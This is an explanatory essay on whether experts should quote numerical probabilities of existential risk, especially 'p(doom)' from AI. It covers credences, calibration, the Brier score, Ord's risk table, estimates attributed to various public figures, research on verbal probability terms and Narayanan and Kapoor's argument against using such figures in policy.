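# Should we quote numerical probabilities of existential risk? The arguments for and against

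## What it means to quote a probability of existential risk

An existential risk is the risk of an event that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example by killing everyone. People who study such risks often express them as a single number, such as 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war over the next century or 10% for artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters, philosophers, computer scientists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether anyone should quote such numbers. The disagreement predates today's AI systems and extends to asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, although most of the recent argument concerns AI.

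An estimate of the probability that AI will kill all humans reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He accused the company and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to the aims their developers intend, replied on X on 8 September that AI could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He worried that the technology might soon improve itself to the point of danger, but he did not explain how it would then kill everyone.

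Insiders call such a figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It means a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, described the term as "suddenly mainstream". The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he was drafting an essay on the subject when the news broke, and that he threw the draft away and started again.

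### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, and a dystopia that nobody can ever end. Permanent loss of control over the future to AI systems would also qualify. A global catastrophe is defined only by the number of deaths, and forecasting researchers commonly set the threshold at more than 10% of the world's people dying within five years.

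Suppose a pandemic killed half of humanity in two years and the survivors rebuilt over the following centuries. That would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would have kept its long-term potential. By contrast, if people peacefully and irreversibly handed all power to AI systems, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Estimates vary a great deal depending on which outcome they describe. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential within a century at about 1 in 1,000, far lower than the chance of a nuclear war. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported that he considers disasters that kill billions more likely than ones that end humanity's prospects. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous computer scientist at a major AI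 laboratory gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. The two outcomes must overlap, because the figures add up to more than 100%. If every extinction counts as disempowerment, the researcher's figures imply a 60% chance that people survive but permanently lose control.

Usage is not uniform. Gowers, for one, uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation of existential risk, for extinction by AI only.

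### Frequency and credence

Probability has two common readings. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens. For example, if 3 in every 1,000 parts from a factory are faulty, the probability that a part is faulty is 0.3%. The set of cases is called the reference class, and the frequency within it is the base rate. There are no past cases of human extinction to count.

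On the other reading, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief. People use p(doom) in this sense. A p(doom) of 20% describes how strongly someone expects doom, given what they know. As *What is "p(doom)"?* explains, it is not a claim that doom has happened 20% of the time in some reference class. Two people can therefore hold different credences about the same event without either having miscounted.

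The usual way to explain what a credence commits someone to is with a bet. A person with a 20% credence in an event regards 20 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. They should be willing to buy the ticket for less or sell it for more. This credence corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 against the event. For extinction, the bet only serves to define the number, since nobody could collect the winnings.

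Credences also constrain one another. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than existential catastrophe. If a person gives 20% to extinction and 10% to existential catastrophe, a bookmaker could sell them a 20-cent ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct, and buy from them a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 if any existential catastrophe occurs. If humanity goes extinct, the two payouts cancel. In any other existential catastrophe, the person owes $1. If neither happens, neither ticket pays. The person loses at least 10 cents in every case. Likewise, a credence in extinction within ten years cannot exceed the credence in extinction within a century.

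People can also use a credence to calculate what to do. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, because more than eight billion people are alive. The result depends on believing that the reduction is real and roughly that large.

### Calibration and the Brier score

There are established ways to check credences about everyday events against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A single outcome proves little. A dry day after a forecast of a 70% chance of rain doesn't in itself make the forecast wrong, because about three in ten days with that forecast should be dry.

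Calibration can be cheap, however. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

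A forecast's Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

In the town with 30% rainy days, the forecaster who always announces 30% gets an average score of 0.21. If a colleague announces 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and is well calibrated at both levels, the colleague's forecasts are more useful and get a better average score of 0.17.

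The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% would raise it to 0.25. In general, someone with credence *q* who states a probability *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

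### From Ord's table to p(doom)

Scholars were quoting odds on humanity's survival well before the current interest in AI. Aird (2020) collected many of their estimates in a public database. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation's odds of surviving the century were no better than even. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 in an informal survey of participants was 19%. Aird warned that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be very independent, because many estimators had seen one another's figures.

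Ord's *The Precipice* gave the practice its best-known example, a table of his personal estimates for the next hundred years. These are its main entries:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks (dystopia, nanotechnology and others) | 1 in 50 |
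| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

If the separate risks were independent, they would combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total. AI accounts for more than half of that total. In estimating the total, Ord assumes that humanity will recognize these dangers and act on them; otherwise, he thinks the risk would be about twice as high.

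Ord asked readers to treat his figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird thought even this margin was surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He was also unsure which disasters Ord's "unaligned AI" covers, for instance whether it includes people deliberately misusing a powerful system.

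The term p(doom) comes from internet forums. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI. In a 2010 comment, he advised against getting one's p(doom) from an organisation that raises money by warning of doom. The term spread among AI researchers and became more widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn about the technology. In December of that year, the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk (2026) rejects that label in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, arguing that nobody has measured or calculated anything.

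Quoted figures now range from zero to near certainty. The list below draws partly on Shendruk, Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and Wright (2026), *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Where the list gives the event only as "doom", the reports of the figure do not define it further.

| Person | Figure | Date | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% | 2024 | "doom" | none stated |
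| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% | 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | none stated |
| James Fodor, critic of Ord's estimates | 0.05% | 2020 | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years |
| Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI | 5–50% | 2023 | "doom" | none stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | August 2026 | "doom" | none stated |
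| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 2025 | a catastrophic outcome | none stated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70% | 2024 | "doom" | none stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI risk writer | above 95% | reported 2026 | "doom" | none stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | reported 2026 | "doom" | 100 years |

Some of these people put little weight on their own figures. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Fodor's 0.05% covers only one route to disaster, and he offered it mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the risk is greater than zero but, Wright reports, has "never known how to put an exact number" on it.

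The event and the deadline matter as much as the percentage. Wright compares Hubinger's figure of above 10% with the roughly 80% Hubinger had earlier given for existential risk from AI. The gap does not show a dramatic change of mind, because the earlier figure had no deadline and covered every kind of existential catastrophe. In the same forum exchange, Hubinger attributed about four fifths of the risk to outcomes that people survive, which left roughly 20% for extinction. Deadlines can also change when a figure is repeated. Eight days after Hubinger's post, Shendruk gave its "next decade" as "by 2030".

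Forecasters try to avoid such confusion by stating the event, deadline and conditions exactly enough that anyone could later judge the result, which they call operationalisation. Harford describes one such project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. Its forecasts of the chance that AI kills about a billion people are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These figures are for a global catastrophe, so they are not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure for extinction.

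### The positions in the dispute

Defenders think people who have a view about these risks should state it as a number, so that others can compare it, question it and hold them to it. Sceptics such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard the forecasts as hunches no more credible than anyone else's and want to keep them out of public policy. Others take the danger seriously but would still drop the single number. One of them is King (2024), who thinks in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term "p(doom)" harms the effort to reduce the risk, partly because people use it for many different events.

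## The case for stating a number

### Dividing money between dangers

A government that wants to protect humanity's future has to divide limited money between reducing the risks from asteroids, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. To do this well, it needs some idea of how much spending on each would reduce the total risk. Calling one threat "serious" and another "remote" only ranks them, while probabilities put them on a common scale that shows whether the first is five times or five thousand times as large.

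Ord's table gives a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance from asteroids or comets. Suppose the same sum of money could either halve the asteroid risk or cut the AI risk by 1 percent of its current size. Halving the asteroid risk would lower the total risk by 1 in 2,000,000. The cut in AI risk would lower it by 1 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times as much. A funder would still have to find out how far money can reduce each risk, because Ord's figures mainly concern the size of the risks, as Aird noted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

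Rough figures can settle some comparisons but not others. Ord says his estimates could be off by a factor of three. Even if he has overstated the AI risk and understated the asteroid risk by that much, AI is still more than 10,000 times as dangerous. But errors of the same size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30. His table therefore makes a much stronger case for prioritizing AI over asteroids than for prioritizing it over pandemics.

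Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, goes further in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that a collection of speculative estimates of much larger risks is more useful for such decisions than a solid estimate of a tiny one. Her essay responds to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), in which Narayanan and Kapoor describe forecasts of extinction by AI as misleading as well as unreliable. Comparing risks on a common scale helps only if the speculative estimates contain some information, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

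### How readers interpret words

Defenders also argue that words often fail to convey what a writer believes. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups could honestly have called such a catastrophe "unlikely".

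In March 1951, American intelligence officers reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

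Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to fix the meaning of such phrases. They began with eleven phrases but cut the list to five because they decided their intelligence was too inexact for finer distinctions. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. Some colleagues liked the chart, some laughed at it, and a group whom Kent called the "poets" objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent also wanted analysts to write "possible", with no adjective and no odds, when something important might happen but nobody could estimate how likely it was. A critic of p(doom) could put extinction by AI in that category and still follow Kent's rules.

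A similar misunderstanding preceded the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to evaluate the plan. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to him that it had "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The vague phrase misled him, though he might still have gone ahead with the invasion if he had read "30%".

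The psychologist David Budescu has tested the effect in experiments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its verbal terms fixed meanings, such as a probability above 90% for "very likely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them altered, and estimate the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the panel's definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside every term. One saw the panel's own range, and the other saw a narrower range within it. The table compares the median estimates of the first two groups with those of the last two.

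| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Giving readers the table of definitions helped only a little. Printing the range in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

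*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of the readings matched the official meaning, compared with 40% when readers saw the numbers.

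These findings should carry over to existential risk fairly well, because people can misread "unlikely" whether or not anyone can ever check the forecast. But they support a more modest practice than quoting p(doom), because Budescu and his colleagues tested words accompanied by ranges, not single percentages on their own. Even the ranges worked poorly for probabilities below 10%, which include most of Ord's estimates. When people saw "very unlikely" beside a range below 10%, their median answer was still 17%.

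Budescu and colleagues also warn that readers can disagree about the event as well as the probability. Their volunteers gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. The researchers advise authors to define the event first, but people who quote a p(doom) often do not.

Words for small probabilities can also lead readers to dismiss terrible risks. Kent noticed that an analyst who calls a 30% chance "improbable" will sound more dismissive than he means to. A 10% chance of extinction is also improbable, but few people who accept that estimate want readers to stop worrying.

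### How much accuracy rounding loses

A precise figure could convey someone's opinion perfectly without adding any true information. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Their data contained 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They calculated Brier scores for the original percentages, then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into a few categories, moved every forecast to the middle of its category, and scored the forecasts again. If the original detail had been noise, rounding would not have made the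 scores worse.

The categories are meant to match how intelligence analysts write. Phrases such as "we judge" in effect divide the probability scale in two, because they mean only that something is more likely than not. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide it into three, and official lists of probability words divide it into seven. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened, with the median in brackets.

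| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven official categories of 2015 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

The losses of superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's participants, look very large partly because their original scores were close to zero. If a forecaster gives an event a 3% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0009. Rounding to two categories turns the 3% into 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, about 69 times as high.

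Friedman and colleagues conclude that precise forecasts contain information and that analysts should state numbers alongside their words. For forecasters as a whole, though, rounding forecasts to seven well-defined terms preserved nearly all the accuracy. The rounding method also assumes that readers translate each term into the middle of its range, which Budescu's volunteers did not do, so in practice words probably lose more accuracy than the table shows.

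This evidence is much harder to apply to existential risk than Budescu's. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts several years ahead. The organisers also needed questions that judges could settle.

The evidence for using numbers is less clear for small probabilities. Among forecasts from 0 to 14%, rounding made the average score of all forecasters 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both. Superforecasters' Brier scores in this range, however, worsened by 86% on average. Every separate risk in Ord's table lies between 0 and 14%, so a seven-term scale would give AI and asteroids the same label. Someone who can tell such risks apart therefore has a good reason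 to use numbers. But the tournament shows only that a small group could make fine distinctions between unlikely events over a few months, not that anyone can do so over a century.

### Being "pinned down"

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that some people avoid numbers because they would rather keep "the cloak of vagueness". But he wrote, "I'd love to be pinned down, to lay my cards on the table". Others could then see where his estimates needed improvement.

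Numerical estimates let readers compare risks and question specific figures. Aird, for example, noticed that Ord rated "other environmental damage", which includes overpopulation and biodiversity loss, as ten times more dangerous than natural pandemics, and he suspected that the environmental figure was too high. If Ord had called both risks "small", Aird could not have spotted the difference.

Vague wording can also protect forecasters from blame. Kent complained that intelligence analysts, himself included, used wording that "absolves us completely of the responsibility". The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the Good Judgment Project, has made a similar complaint about political pundits, who are rarely held to account for their predictions. His slides, *How much better can we get*, list the range of probabilities that people attach to common phrases, such as 21% to 84% for "distinct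 possibility". A pundit who calls a war a distinct possibility can take credit if it breaks out and deny having predicted it if it doesn't. According to *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, most published forecasts are vague about both the event and its likelihood.

Hickman gives an example from the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow "probably won't move on Ukraine". On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on 9 February an Al Jazeera headline said that Russia would not invade. Over the same period, Metaculus users' combined forecast of an invasion rose from 34% to 45%, and then to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast showed readers how much opinion was changing, which they could not have worked out from the headlines.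 But Hickman chose the case knowing how it ended, so it illustrates the benefit without showing how often such forecasts do well.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a forecasting tournament might produce different numbers if someone repeated it. Hickman replies that changing estimates don't discredit forecasts of AI risk, because estimates ought to move as evidence arrives and recording the movement is part of their value. This is a fair reply if people can point to the evidence that moved them, since estimates that follow fashion would also change.

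Stating numbers can also expose mistakes in reasoning, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at 1 in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate of existential risk to 1 in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it gives 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times the person's total. Hickman also calls the change tenfold when it is thousandfold, so she may have meant to start from 1 in 10,000, which would remove the contradiction. Nobody could have found the error if she had written only that the person was "barely worried" and would become "somewhat more worried".

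Under Ord's kind of accountability, critics can examine an estimate and the reasons for it before the outcome is known. Tetlock's kind requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, and nobody would be left to do that after extinction. As a partial remedy, Hickman suggests watching who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the shorter term and trusting their longer-term forecasts less.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

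The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) in reply to the many people who feel that probabilities apply only to things like coins and dice, and that a percentage for something that can happen only once is made up.

Alexander thinks that anyone who accepts a phrase like "very unlikely" has no good reason to reject a number. Nobody objects if the head of an expert team says that humans are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. But they are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, and these probabilities plainly differ. The team could invent more phrases and hope everyone interprets them the same way, or it could use percentages, which people already understand.

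Alexander then considers Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Suppose they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. The event is unique, but 17% has properties that 38% does not. The group's forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on the group's numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. He sees no reason not to call a number with these properties a probability.

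This convincingly answers anyone who thinks unique events cannot have useful probabilities. It is weaker support for quoting p(doom), because Samotsvety's 17% is special due to the forecasters' long record on questions whose answers became known. Their skill might extend to human extinction, but the impeachment example cannot show that it does. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

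Alexander's most disputed claim is that a probability need not indicate how much someone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A coin that someone suspects of bias, without knowing in which direction, also gets 50%, as does a mysterious process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Alexander compares this with answering "no" to both "Do vaccines cause autism?" and "Does drinking monkey blood cause autism?" Many careful studies support the first answer, while the second is based on nobody having had a reason to suspect a link.

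On this view, someone who knew nothing about AI should put the chance of it destroying the world at 50%. Most people find that absurd, and Alexander takes this reaction as proof that they do know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (Chugg and Masrani, 2024), a podcast episode that answers each of his arguments, objects strongly to his use of 50%. One difficulty is that the answer depends on how people divide the possibilities. Someone who knew nothing and considered two outcomes, destruction and survival, would give each 50%. If they split survival into keeping control of the future and losing it, they would give destruction only a third.

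Alexander regards a probability as the result of someone's reasoning, which may be careful or careless. When people mention that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, they are reporting an expert's belief, much as they might report that climatologists believe in global warming. His estimate gives others a reason to read his arguments, but does not replace them.

### False precision

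The most common complaint about such numbers is that they look more exact than the knowledge behind them. America's National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog post by an Alzheimer's researcher, criticises Ord on the same grounds. Ord put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 10% and 50%. The blogger asks what justifies those limits, why 9% and 51% fall outside them, and whether every value in between is equally likely. Ord had defended numbers by pointing out that a "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. The blogger answers that the honest range for an unprecedented event is probably about that wide, so "grave risk" may be as accurate as anyone can be.

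Defenders of numbers can reply that using a word instead leaves the writer just as uncertain and also makes the reader unsure what the word means. A writer who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99% can say so, and will be better understood than one who writes "grave". Numbers can be as rough as the writer likes. Even in the tournaments, about three quarters of forecasts were multiples of 5%. Writers can also state separately how good their evidence is. Friedman and colleagues point out that people are highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, although intelligence analysts often confuse confidence with probability.

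Giving a range instead of a single number is still clear, but it weakens the argument that numbers help people decide where to spend money. Very uncertain forecasters who are honest will give wide ranges, which are less useful for ranking dangers. A range from 1% to 99%, for example, shows readers how little the forecaster knows but doesn't help them choose between funding work on AI and on engineered pandemics.

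Critics can also answer that readers drop the range when they repeat an estimate. *The Precipice book review* begins by reporting that Ord put the probability of human extinction in the next century at 1 in 6. This replaces existential catastrophe with extinction and omits Ord's margin of error. The reviewer was also struck that an Oxford academic had stated such numbers in "such a calculated manner". Kent's office had a similar worry decades earlier, when it had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide up a future stockpile of nuclear material. It surrounded the tables with warnings and, in case someone separated them from the text, printed across them in red that nobody should use them without the cautionary material.

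Readers pay attention to a range when it is shown to them. In the 2009 experiment, those who saw a narrower range beside "very likely" gave bounds about 11 percentage points apart, compared with 23 points for those who saw the panel's wider range. Writers can therefore help by putting the range in the same sentence as the estimate, instead of in a caption or appendix. Budescu and his colleagues did not test what those readers would have told someone else a week later.

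## The case against using these numbers in public policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can state a credence clearly, with an honest range, and still give a government no good reason to act on it. Their argument is about what a democratic state owes the people whose freedom it restricts.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

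If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, nobody would believe the figure without asking for evidence. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because others can ignore them. But citizens cannot ignore a law, so a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to them, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

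The argument combines this principle with two factual claims. The first is that the policies under discussion would restrict freedom and impose large burdens that fall unevenly. If a government barred companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, the people and businesses that benefit from such models would have to give up those benefits to guard against a speculative future risk. The second is that no forecaster can justify any particular probability of extinction by AI. Forecasters usually defend an estimate by pointing to past frequencies, a tested theory or their own record, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none is available here. Without such support, forecasters can state their own belief but can't give citizens a reason to share it.

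Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and largely agree with Scott Alexander about that. They object to the quality of these estimates, so better evidence could in theory change their minds, though they don't expect it to. Their objection applies only to public policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction risk as research, and they think the results may help companies and other private decision-makers.

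Narayanan and Kapoor would let governments use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on the job market. People can check these forecasts against what happens and learn which forecasters to trust. Preparing for economic disruption is also less drastic than halting AI development, so it matters less if some reasonable people remain unconvinced. But the milestones need careful definition. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results did not show whether AI would replace workers.

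Critics of using these numbers in policy want forecasters to explain the method and evidence behind each estimate of extinction risk, not to stop publishing estimates. Their model is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. The organisers published the participants' reasoning in detail. The critics think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an aggregate of researchers' numbers.

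How much the argument rules out depends on how strictly one reads its principle. If a state could act only on beliefs that all reasonable people accept, it could hardly govern, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many ordinary laws, such as those on drugs or taxation. Under a weaker reading, officials need only give reasons the public can scrutinise. That still rules out a figure like Hubinger's, which he posted without explaining how AI would kill everyone, but not an estimate that came with a detailed argument, even if many readers found the argument unconvincing. A government could also restrict AI without quoting any probability of extinction, for example by citing evidence about how existing systems behave.

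### Turning fears into numbers and back

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers give policymakers any information. In their account, experts turn vague fears about AI into "pseudo-precise numbers", and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. The fears gain authority in the process, because people are used to probabilities that come from data and tend to trust numbers more than words.

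Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency responsible for competition and consumer protection. Khan described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Her description bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for a figure about a thousand times lower, roughly 1 in 7,000.

They blame such confusion on a lack of training. Most people sort very small numbers into categories like "insignificantly small", so an official may react the same way to a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk. An official who instead multiplies 1% by billions of lives may conclude that even halting AI development is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people stated their fears directly. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of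 extinction from AI a global priority without giving a probability, but they admire its bluntness.

Defenders of numbers could equally cite Khan's remark. If she had only called herself an optimist, listeners would probably have assumed that she thought disaster very unlikely. Giving a number revealed the misunderstanding, as Sherman Kent's "65 to 35" had done for "a serious possibility". But two officials can agree on 15% and still disagree about how worried to be.

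### The burden of proof

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters may also underestimate the danger from AI, but they set this possibility aside because people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions. They argue that those people must defend the estimates against the charge of exaggeration, including the suspicion that worried people are more likely to become forecasters of AI risk. They would want to examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

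A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have no basis for their own confident claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. They left their argument for that claim to a later essay. Without that argument, the reader thought, the uncertainty favoured neither restricting AI nor leaving it alone.

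Leaving AI unrestricted is also a policy. It exposes people to whatever risk exists, and they can ask the government to justify it too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that liberal states need stronger reasons for coercing people than for leaving them alone. This presumption is most convincing when people endanger mainly themselves, but states routinely restrict activities that endanger others, such as running a chemical plant.

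A rule about who has to prove what also doesn't establish how large the risk is. The risk may be 10% even if the advocates of restriction fail to show it. Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid this problem by recommending policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader liked this idea but wanted the policies to do more good than harm if the risk is high, too. Requiring companies to report serious accidents might pass both tests. A long halt to AI development would not, because it would do much more harm than good if the risk were negligible, though it might be well justified if the risk were 10%. To decide on measures like that, governments have to judge how likely the disaster is.

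Another commenter pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) does not measure. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids on the assumption that nobody intervenes. If they assumed that humanity would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, their estimate might fall almost to zero, but people would still need to prepare. For AI, "nobody intervenes" is hard to define, since companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that. Forecasters could help by giving one estimate with a policy in place and another without it. The best-known figures don't come in such pairs, and Ord's total of 1 in 6 already assumes that humanity will respond.

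### Equal probabilities, unequal evidence

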